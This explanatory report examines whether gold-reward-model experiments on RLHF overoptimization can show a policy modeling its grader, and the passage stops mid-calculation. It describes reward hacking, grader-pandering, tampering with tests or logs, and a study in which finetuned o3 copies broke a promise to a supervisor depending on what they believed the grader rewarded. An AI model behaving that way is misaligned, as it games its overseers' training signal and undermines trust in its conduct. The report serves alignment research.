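# Why synthetic gold-reward-model experiments cannot exhibit evaluator modeling

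## What is a gold-reward-model experiment, and what is evaluator modeling?

Developers often train a language model using a second model that scores its outputs. A gold-reward-model experiment is a controlled study of how this training goes wrong. Researchers choose one scoring model, define its scores as the truth, train another scoring model to imitate it, and then optimize a language model to score well on the imitation. This report examines the claim that such experiments cannot exhibit evaluator modeling, in which a language model represents whatever scores it and shapes its outputs according to what it expects the scorer to reward.

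Much of the measured evidence on how far one can safely optimize against a learned score comes from gold-reward-model experiments. If it is true that these experiments cannot exhibit evaluator modeling, that evidence may not apply to models that do reason about their scorers. But "cannot" conflates three assertions about a given experiment: that evaluator modeling was impossible, that it was possible but not needed to explain the result, or that it occurred but the measurements did not reveal it. Showing that it was not needed, for instance, does not show that it was impossible.

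### From human raters to a gold model

The experiments imitate reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. RLHF begins with a prompt, such as a request to summarize an article. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes two or more outputs, and a person marks the best one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, usually another language model with an extra component that returns a single number, which should be higher for outputs a person would prefer. The policy then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them in place of the person, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many times.

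A reward model imperfectly imitates the people whose choices it learned from. Early in training, outputs that score higher are usually ones people like more. With enough further optimization, the score keeps rising while the quality people would report starts to fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this overoptimization and set out to measure it precisely enough to predict it.

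The obstacle was the expense of measuring true quality with human judgments. To draw a curve, researchers must measure how good the policy's outputs really are at many points along the optimization, and repeat this for every reward model size and every amount of training data they want to compare. Because the effects are small, each point takes a large number of judgments.

Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a large, fixed reward model, called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of the policy's outputs, always marking the output with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. They then optimized the policy against a proxy alone and scored the resulting outputs with the gold model. The researchers define the gold score as the truth within the experiment, so they don't need to show that the gold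 model judges outputs well. But this means the design captures only the gap between the gold model and its proxies. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their setting leaves out is the gap between the labels and what people actually intend.

To measure how much optimization has taken place, which is the curve's horizontal axis, Gao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimized policy from the initial one, or KL distance for short. To estimate it, one samples many outputs from the optimized policy, divides each output's probability under the optimized policy by its probability under the initial one, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the policy has not changed, the KL distance is zero. At one nat (the unit for natural logarithms), the optimized policy's outputs are typically about 2.7 times as probable as they were at the start, and at six nats about 400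 times. KL distance measures any change in the policy, so it can be large even when reward has not increased.

Gao and colleagues optimize against the proxy in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The researchers draw n outputs for the same prompt and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. The KL distance depends only on n, and for large n it is roughly ln(n) − 1. A thousand draws give about 6 nats and 60,000 give about 10, so the computation needed grows quickly with KL distance.

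### Four ways for a measure to fail

Overoptimization is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four kinds of breakdown. In its setup, a regulator has a goal but can see only a metric, and selects or acts on that metric. The basketball examples below come from *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017), the post that the 2018 paper expands.

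- *Regressional*: the metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for lucky noise. Height goes with basketball ability, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player, who stands 6′3″.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
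- *Causal*: someone intervenes on the metric by a route that does not affect the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that tall people play well, and takes up basketball.
- *Adversarial*: another agent, with a goal of its own, brings about the collapse. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

The first three can all arise without a second agent, and so without anyone trying to fool the proxy. Gao and colleagues use answer length to show how two of them would look in a reward model. If longer answers are better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps, which is extremal failure. If informative answers merely tend to be long, the proxy may learn to reward length itself, and padding will then raise the score without adding information, which is causal failure.

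The adversarial kind is harder to define, and later writers have used "adversarial" more loosely than Manheim and Garrabrant did. In their paper, the collapse comes from "an agent with different goals than the regulator" and takes two forms. In one, which they call adversarial misalignment, the agent applies its own selection "knowing the regulator will apply different selection pressure" based on the metric.

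A small model in their paper shows how much the knowledge matters. The regulator's metric is its goal plus some other quantity, $M_R = G_R + X$. The agent sees this choice of metric and then selects on $M_A = G_A \cdot X$, its own goal multiplied by the same quantity. If $X$ is centered on zero, $M_A$ has no correlation with $G_A over the full set of states. But the regulator then keeps only the states where $M_R$ is high. $X$ is positive in most of those states, so among them a high $M_A$ does go with a high $G_A$. The agent's choice of metric therefore works because of the selection the regulator makes afterward.

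The other form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal story in which the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. In a cobra effect, the regulator sets an incentive, which the equations represent by adding the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goal. RLHF looks more like this than like adversarial misalignment, since reward is an incentive that the developer sets. But the likeness is only partial unless one can say what goal the policy had before it was trained on the reward.

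Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, later described the adversarial kind as one system exploiting the optimization it expects from another. His example is electricity markets that set prices by a known optimization procedure. Owners of power plants and power lines could move those prices by timing maintenance strategically, and Enron did so legally. Manheim also allows that a system's model of its opponent may be implicit in the system as a whole rather than contained in a separate part, which would make the model harder to detect.

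Gao and colleagues define adversarial Goodhart less fully, as occurring when "the policy actively manipulates the proxy", without mentioning the agent's separate goal or its knowledge of the selection to come. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) similarly describes adversaries who try to game the chosen proxy. "Actively manipulates" could describe a policy that works out what the proxy rewards and supplies it, or one whose training reinforced behavior that happened to exploit a flaw in the proxy. Gao and colleagues evidently mean something strategic, because they doubt that their models were powerful enough for it, but their definition gives no test for telling the two apart.

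Some of the looseness was there from the start. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, argued that the adversarial category was very broad and was defined in terms of agents, while other categories were defined statistically. Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had themselves said this category was less clear than the rest.

### What counts as evaluator modeling

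Evaluator modeling is a narrower notion that can be defined without settling what a policy's goals are. The definition here builds on three conditions, called fit, representation and dependence. "The grader" means whatever scores the output: a reward model, a judge model, a test script or a person.

*Fit* means that the policy's outputs match what the grader rewards. Any successful training produces fit. If a reward model favors long answers, the policy will learn to write long answers, but an observer can't infer anything from this alone about the process inside the policy that generates them.

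*Representation* means that the policy holds information from which one could predict the grader's verdicts. A decent grader mostly rewards good work, so a policy that represents only the quality of an answer also holds information that predicts the verdicts fairly well. Showing that the policy represents the grader itself requires cases where the verdict doesn't match the quality, such as when a test script accepts a wrong program.

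*Dependence* means that the policy's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change. "Belief" here means an internal state that carries the information and affects the output; it implies nothing about experience. Suppose researchers get a policy to believe that the grader prefers short answers, while it still believes that the user likes long ones. If its answers get shorter, the output depends on the belief about the grader.

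Evaluator modeling consists of representation and dependence together. Representation alone may not affect behavior. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) uses "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's narrative. A model can reason this way at length and then do what it would have done anyway. A change in behavior is also weak evidence unless one has checked for representation. A sentence about the grader in the prompt might change the output simply because its wording suggests a certain style, or because the model infers that the user must want the same thing.

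*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same distinction. It calls a policy reward-seeking only to the extent that the policy represents the grader, the reward signal or the oversight process and acts on its beliefs about that process. On this definition, the degree of reward-seeking can vary with the setting. The same model might reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training and fall back on simple habits in ordinary chat. Evidence from one kind of task therefore does not establish whether the model is reward-seeking on another.

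Their definition also leaves open why a policy would care about its grader's approval. The policy may pursue approval as an end in itself or to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. Adversarial misalignment in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense requires an agent whose goal differs from the regulator's, but evaluator modeling does not. A policy that modeled its grader in order to do exactly what its developers wanted would meet both conditions for evaluator modeling without being adversarial.

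Reward hacking means scoring highly by exploiting a flaw in the grader, and it can happen without evaluator modeling. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a reinforcement-learning agent learned to loop endlessly and crash into targets that gave points, and it never finished the race. Training had made the point-scoring moves more likely, which is enough to explain the behavior. Højmark and colleagues exclude this case from their definition because it doesn't require the agent to represent its scorer.

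Evaluator modeling can also happen without reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues took a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model, from a run without safety training, and finetuned two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards honesty while OpenAI's leadership prefers completed tasks; in the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The copy trained on documents describing an honesty-rewarding grader broke its promise 9% of the time, and the other copy 87% of the time. A model that followed the leadership's preferences would have shown the opposite pattern. When the first copy keeps its promise, it exploits no flaw in any grader, and someone who watched only that copy would see a model that nearly always keeps its word.

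## What did the original experiment measure, and what did it find?

Gao and colleagues recorded proxy and gold scores at many points during optimization and looked for a formula that predicts the gold score from the KL distance. They measured how well the formula fit, but did not measure either of the two conditions that make up evaluator modeling.

### How the experiment ran

Gao and colleagues worked in the setting of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions. The prompts were plain-language instructions for many kinds of task. The policies were GPT-3-type models with 1.2 billion (1.2B) or 6B parameters, first finetuned on human-written demonstrations. The gold model was InstructGPT's 6B reward model. The proxies ranged from 3 million (3M) to 3B parameters, so the largest was half the size of the gold model. The researchers left out two smaller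 proxies because they predicted the gold labels hardly better than chance.

The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained each proxy on up to 90,000 of them and held out the other 10,000 to test how well it predicted unseen gold labels. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. Afterward, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

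Developers who use RLHF often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. The penalty grows with the policy's KL distance from that point. Gao and colleagues set this penalty to zero in all but one group of experiments.

For best-of-n, the exact formula behind the approximation ln(n) − 1 is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula can be derived by assuming that no two outputs tie. If the proxy scores a fraction $u$ of the initial policy's outputs below a given output, that output wins only if the other $n-1$ draws all score below it. Best-of-n therefore makes it $n u^{n-1}$ times as probable as it was under the initial policy. The KL distance is the average logarithm of this ratio among winners. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ among winners, the distance is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, the largest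 number in the experiment.

In one example from the paper's appendix, the 1.2B policy answers the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a 12M proxy scores the answers. Of ten answers, the proxy scores "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score is 0.48. The best of 100 is about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 is about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model rates this above the sponge, so within the experiment the pothole answer is the better one. Scores for a single question vary irregularly like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

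### Two formulas for the gold score

Gao and colleagues write their formulas in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, because KL distance behaves like the square of a distance. Suppose gold scores follow a bell curve and one could select on them directly. The best of n draws would then lie roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the average, which for large n is nearly proportional to $d$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a matching upper limit for a model with bell-curve rewards, in which a policy at a KL distance of K nats can gain at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. Perfect optimization would therefore give a nearly straight line in $d$, and the fitted curves bend away from it.

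For best-of-n and for reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $R$ is the gold score. The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and can vary with the proxy's size and the amount of its training data. A larger α means a steeper rise, and a larger β means that the rise gives way to a fall sooner.

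The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak lies at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \quad \text{with height } \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β for the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak lies at

$$d = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right), \quad \text{with height } \beta d.$$

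With invented best-of-n coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws. At 1,000 draws the score is within 0.01 of the peak but still rising, so a researcher who stopped there would have seen no decline. At 60,000 draws, $d$ is 3.16 and the score has fallen to 1.16. Halving β moves the peak to 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion draws.

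With α = 1 and β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, again invented values, the score peaks at 1.79 when $d = \exp(1.5)$, or 4.48, which corresponds to 20 nats. Because the peak's location depends exponentially on α/β, lowering β to 0.35 moves the peak to 41 nats and raises the peak score to 2.24. A modest error in the fitted β would therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how long one can safely keep optimizing.

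The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement-learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 draws, and it held when they extended the experiment to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula after seeing all the data, as they note in the 2023 conference version of the paper, though they fitted its coefficients to the early part of each run and checked them on the rest. That formula also fails close to the start, where its slope becomes infinite. A variant with $\log(1+d)$ avoids this problem but extrapolated considerably worse. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, though it eventually grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

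### What changes the curves, and what does not

With the 1.2B policy and 90,000 training comparisons, larger proxies gave higher gold scores. In best-of-n, both coefficients, α and β, change smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, the same α fits proxies of every size, and only β changes, falling as the proxy grows. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold score from the proxy's size.

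*Data size.* Training on more comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times did not. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues propose such a rule for the height of the peak. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons M, whichever is smaller. They argue that comparisons carry information only about the responses that appear in them, so a policy cannot do better than to pick the best of those. They tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold range over which $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%. For their smallest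 proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variance in the peaks and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference too small to distinguish them well. With noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better for the two larger proxies. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse throughout. Under either logarithmic form, each further gain requires multiplying the amount of data already collected.

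*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives an example from reinforcement learning. With a smaller dataset, the proxy was less accurate and overoptimization under ordinary PPO began earlier. This comparison is less controlled because the prompts changed along with the amount of data.

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n to reach the same result. Best-of-n only searches among outputs that the initial policy already produces, whereas each PPO step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and the KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak gold score. KL distance is therefore a poor scale for comparing methods, though it is reasonable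 for comparing runs of the same method.

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but did not change the gold score at that distance. For the gold score, the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Leo Gao, posting as leogao in an online discussion of the paper, added that the result had not been reproduced in some other settings but had been in other environments. A commenter there pointed out that the penalized and unpenalized runs must have produced different policies that happened to get similar gold scores. Gao had no firm explanation, but guessed that the additional steps in the penalized runs were responsible.

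The comparison between policy sizes is the most relevant to evaluator modeling, since a more capable policy ought to be better at finding what its grader rewards. Gao and colleagues optimized the 1.2B and the 6B policy against the same 12M proxy, and repeated the comparison with a 3B proxy. The larger policy started with better outputs and gained less from optimization. But both policies reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold score was almost the same too. Gao and colleagues use that gap to measure how far a policy exploits the proxy. By that measure, the larger policy exploited its proxy about as much as the smaller one, although the researchers had expected it to overoptimize faster.

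Two policy sizes are weak evidence for a trend. Gao called the evidence "very preliminary" in the online discussion, and according to the paper, a closer study could find trends that this one missed. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared four policy sizes from 0.6B to 8B on story writing, with a 4B language model as the proxy judge. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing between two stories, the two smallest policies reached their best gold rating near the end of about 460 training steps, the 4B policy around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. When the judge answered directly, larger policies achieved higher gold ratings. The early peak does not directly contradict the 2022 result, because Raychev and colleagues count training steps, and a larger policy may cover more KL distance per step. Each of their curves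 also comes from a single run. Still, their result makes it unsafe to assume that policy size never matters.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) relies on that assumption, citing the finding of Gao and colleagues as a reason for using a policy of only 410M parameters. A tentative result about two policy sizes can therefore lead researchers to avoid the larger policies that would test it.

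### What the coefficients stand for

Gao and colleagues connect their formulas to the four kinds of Goodhart failure, beginning with the regressional kind. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow bell curves. Center both on zero. Among outputs with proxy score $\hat{x}$, the average gold score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

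If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, half of every gain in proxy score is also a gain in gold score, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Since the measured gold scores do fall, noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

The proxy and gold scores both rise roughly linearly in $d$ at first, the gold score less steeply. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the two slopes as the amount of regressional failure. On this reading, α is the gain that remains after the loss due to noise. They add that causal failure would look much the same in their data.

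They attribute β mostly to extremal failure, because optimization moves the policy's outputs away from those the proxy was trained on. On this reading, β falls as proxy size increases because larger proxies score unfamiliar outputs more accurately.

The same reading yields a prediction for iterated RLHF, in which developers periodically collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. Split a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, and assume that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. The gold score becomes

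$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

Each round restarts the curve in its early, steep part, which adds $\beta d \log k$ to the result but does not change the α term. New reward models should therefore reduce extremal failure and leave regressional failure unchanged.

These assignments are interpretations of the shape of a curve. No experiment in the paper varied one kind of failure while holding the others fixed. A commenter in the online discussion doubted that the effects could be separated so neatly, and leogao agreed in part, saying that independent noise can be split off cleanly but "the rest is a bit blurry". The difficulty is greatest for β. If a policy deliberately steered toward outputs that the proxy overrates, the gold score would fall as well, and the fitted β would include that fall without identifying its cause. Examining the outputs might have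 helped, but Gao said that the team had done little qualitative analysis of them.

Gao and colleagues also do not expect their results to capture adversarial failure, but for a different reason: they consider the models "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". This is a judgment about what GPT-3-type models could do in 2022, and the paper reports no test of it. They consider it plausible that later systems will be capable enough, warn that the scaling laws "may break down" when that happens, and advise caution in extrapolating from them. The next section considers whether the experiment's design would also keep a stronger policy from modeling its evaluator.

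The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2023 omits much of this. It still names regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failure, but discusses only the first. Gao and colleagues also removed the attribution of β to extremal failure and the explicit advice against extrapolation. The list of limitations keeps a shorter form of the warning, in which they describe their systems as too weak to cause adversarial Goodhart and allow that it may bring "phase changes that break the trends seen in this paper". A reader who knows only the conference version could easily miss how narrow the paper's claim was.

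Gao and colleagues also add to that list that the synthetic design can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. One reason is that when both models overrate the same bad output, the gold score does not fall, so the experiment registers no failure. Both versions also list the possibility that the results will not carry over to human raters, since reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people.

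### Later studies with the same design

Other researchers soon adopted the design. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used it to test whether combining several proxies helps. The paper also explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate how human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, 2024) extended the study of overoptimization to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Quality declined at high KL distances with these methods too, often before the policy had finished one pass through its training data.

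The table compares the original experiment with four studies from 2025 and 2026. The one not yet discussed, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses judges that reason before they score. Between 2022 and 2026, the largest gold model in these studies grew from 6B to 120B parameters, while the largest policy grew only from 6B to 8B. The policies improved more than their parameter counts suggest, since a recent 4B model is far more capable than a GPT-3-type model of similar size.

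| Study | Gold model | Proxy | Policy | Information about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | InstructGPT reward model, 6B | GPT-3-type reward models, 3M–3B | GPT-3-type, 1.2B and 6B; PPO and best-of-n | None described; ordinary instructions |
| *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* | AlpacaFarm reward model, 7B | Much smaller reward models, retrained over several rounds | Pythia, 410M | None described; ordinary instructions |
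| Liu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3 judges, 1.7B–14B | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B; reinforcement learning | None described; ordinary instructions |
| Aouad and colleagues | Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Qwen3 reward models, 0.6B–4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, weights never updated; best-of-n up to 8,192 | None described; ordinary user prompts |
| Raychev and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, finetuned on votes for Reddit stories | Qwen3 judges, 0.6B–14B | Qwen3, 0.6B–8B, with reasoning switched off; trained on the judge's choices | None; the published prompt only asks for a story |

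## Why can the policy in that experiment not model its evaluator?

The only reason Gao and colleagues give for leaving adversarial failure out of their results is that their models were too weak for it. The design of the experiment suggests further reasons. The prompts don't describe a grader. The policy answers without first writing out its reasoning, gets one reply per prompt, and has nothing to inspect or influence. In best-of-n, its weights never change. Each of these features might make evaluator modeling impossible for any policy, or it might only have stopped the models of 2022, in which case a stronger policy could do it in the same experiment.

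### What the policy knows about its grader

In the original experiment, PPO uses the scores to update the policy's weights, but the scores never appear in the policy's input text.

The policy therefore cannot know its proxy's particular flaws at the start, because they depend on accidents such as which comparisons the proxy learned from. No policy could know in advance that a certain 12M proxy would give a high score to a riddle answer about a tornado. A policy could, however, have general knowledge of what graders tend to favor. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes the exploitation of surface features, such as length and agreement with the user, as the most common form of reward hacking. Even with the grader left out of the prompt, a policy that had read this survey could guess that an unfamiliar grader favors long, agreeable answers, and it would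 often be right.

But the policy also needs a use for what it knows. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion from 2024, contains a thought experiment that shows when tracking reward is useful to a network. A network chooses between two slot-machine arms, and only the left one pays. The network has no input, so it can only learn to pull left, and it keeps pulling left if someone swaps the arms after training. Suppose instead that a network receives its own history of rewards as input and is trained through many swaps. After a new swap, it pulls the wrong arm perhaps five times and then switches, even though its weights are frozen. If its input stated which arm currently pays, the network would learn to use that too, and would not need the five failures.

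The policy in a gold-reward-model experiment resembles the network without input. The same proxy scores every output throughout a run, and nothing in the prompts varies with the proxy. A policy that represented its grader could ultimately get no more reward than one that habitually wrote what this proxy scores highly. Evaluator modeling is therefore unnecessary here, though still possible.

### What it can compute and do

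GPT-3-type policies begin their answer immediately, so any reasoning they wrote about the grader would be part of the response, and the proxy would score it. They could still reason without writing it down, because a language model runs many layers of computation before it produces each token. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without putting them into words, so they do not rely on written reasoning to measure reward-seeking.

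Within those layers, the policy can probably make a short inference, such as going from "graders tend to like lists" to writing a list. It probably can't work out who is training it, what the grading instructions contain and where they go wrong, because that takes a much longer chain of inference. The lack of written reasoning therefore limits how elaborately the policy can model its evaluator, and it also deprives researchers of the easiest way to notice such modeling.

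The limits on what the policy can do are stricter. A policy that returns one piece of text cannot open the proxy's code, run it on a draft or overwrite the score. It also cannot shape a later proxy, because the researchers fix the proxy before optimization starts. The initial policy did write the answers used to train the proxies, and in iterated RLHF an optimized policy also influences later proxies this way. Wang and colleagues classify rewriting tests and tampering with logs separately, as environment-level exploitation, and a policy that can only return a single text reply can do neither.

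The experiment also excludes the behavior described in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, which formally analyzes an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. If people send this agent a large reward to tell it that the world is in a good state, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself the good thing. No observation can prove that conclusion wrong, so the agent has an incentive to take over the sending. The policy in the experiment cannot observe its reward, so it cannot reach that conclusion, and it has no means of intervening to act on it.

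Evaluator modeling requires much less freedom to act than tampering, which the restriction on action rules out. The reply goes straight to the grader, so a policy that believes its grader favors confident answers can still pander to it by writing one.

### What the two optimization methods can teach it

Best-of-n cannot create evaluator modeling because it does not change the policy's weights. The policy therefore has no disposition after selection that it lacked before. This follows logically and holds for policies of any strength.

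But best-of-n can select the outputs of a policy that already models its evaluator some of the time. Suppose that a share $q$ of the initial policy's outputs comes from evaluator modeling, and that the proxy scores these outputs above all others. The best of $n$ draws is then one of them with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If one output in a thousand is of this kind, selection from 1,000 draws picks one at most 63% of the time. If only one in a million is, the limit is 0.1% at 1,000 draws and about 6% at 60,000. These are limits because selection can pick such an output only when one is drawn. If outputs of this kind score no better than the rest, their share stays at $q$. The KL distance depends only on the number of draws, $n$, so for a given $n$ it is the same in all of these cases.

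For GPT-3-type policies finetuned on human demonstrations, $q$ was presumably close to zero. This is less certain for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the much more recent policy in the best-of-n experiment by Aouad and colleagues.

According to one answer in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, best-of-n optimizes for reward because it searches for the output with the highest score. This is true of the whole procedure, in which the researchers sample outputs, score them with the proxy and keep the best one. But the policy only generates the outputs, and it would generate the same ones whichever proxy scored them.

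PPO does change the weights. In the simplest method of this family, which PPO refines, each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ changes the weights $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

$$\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $r$ is the proxy score, $b$ is a typical score and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the output. The gradient is the direction in which the weights must move to make this output more likely. The score only determines how far they move, and whether forward or backward. An output that scores above $b$ becomes more likely, and the update tends to strengthen whatever computation inside the network produced it.

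Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, builds an influential argument on this mechanism. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. At that moment the robot is mostly recognizing trash and moving toward it, so the reward strengthens those processes. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button unless the robot was already having them and they helped to produce the action.

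By the same reasoning, PPO will strengthen evaluator modeling if it already occurs in some outputs and those outputs score better. *Physics of RL* (2026) turns this into a toy model. It sorts a policy's attempts into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that rely on habits specific to the task, and follows the share $p$ of the first sort through training. The dynamics resemble the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, which in its plainest form is

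$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(1-p)\,(R_{\text{grader}} - R_{\text{habit}}).$$

Here $R_{\text{grader}}$ is the average reward for attempts that involve reasoning about the reward, and $R_{\text{habit}}$ is the average for the others. If $p$ is zero, it stays at zero, and if the two averages are equal, it does not change. If $R_{\text{grader}}$ exceeds $R_{\text{habit}}$ by a constant amount, the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$ grows at a constant rate, so a share that starts at one in a million takes only three times as long to reach one half as a share that starts at one in a hundred. However, actual training samples a limited number of attempts, and a pattern that appears once in a million attempts may never come up.

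The full toy model also assumes that both kinds of attempt improve with practice and that what the policy learns on one task partly transfers to others. The policy can then end up relying on habits even if reasoning about the reward starts with an advantage, provided that the habits improve quickly enough. Greater variety among the training tasks favors reasoning about the reward, as long as that skill transfers between tasks at least as well as the habits do. The post describes several of these assumptions as unrealistic, and it proposes experiments to check the model but reports none.

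The toy model gives little reason to expect evaluator modeling to spread in the gold-reward-model design. Although the instructions cover many tasks, a single proxy scores them all, so a habit such as writing longer answers transfers just as widely as evaluator modeling. A policy that knows nothing specific about the proxy also gains only a small initial advantage from thinking about it. The outcome would depend heavily on how often the initial policy already thinks about graders. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* mainly examines this dependence, showing how the strategies a model happens to try first can decide which one it ends up with. PPO therefore does not rule out evaluator modeling in principle, and how far a policy develops it depends on the starting model.

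Capability affects evaluator modeling through the other routes. A more capable policy knows more about graders in general, can infer more before it starts writing, and is more likely to occasionally produce outputs aimed at the grader, which PPO can then reinforce. The experiment's design doesn't limit capability. Gao and colleagues chose models that were available to them in 2022, and anyone can repeat the procedure with stronger ones.

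### Two policies at one point on the curve

Suppose that a policy in such an experiment did model its evaluator. The published measurements would not show it. Write $g(x,y)$ for the gold score of an output and $\pi_0$ for the initial policy. The two quantities on the axes are

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[g(x,y)\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

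The prompts, the gold model and the initial policy are fixed, so the gold score and the KL distance depend only on the probability the policy gives each output. Two networks that agree on the probability of every output have the same gold score, proxy score and KL distance, however they compute those probabilities. If they agree at every checkpoint of a run, they also yield the same fitted α and β.

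A small invented case shows what this hides. Answers are either short or long, and the initial policy writes a long one 20% of the time. Through some flaw, the proxy scores long answers at 0.8 and short ones at −0.2. The gold scores are −0.4 for long answers and 0.1 for short ones. Both sets of scores average zero for the initial policy. After training, the policy writes long answers 90% of the time. Its proxy score has risen to 0.70 and its gold score has fallen to −0.35. The KL distance is

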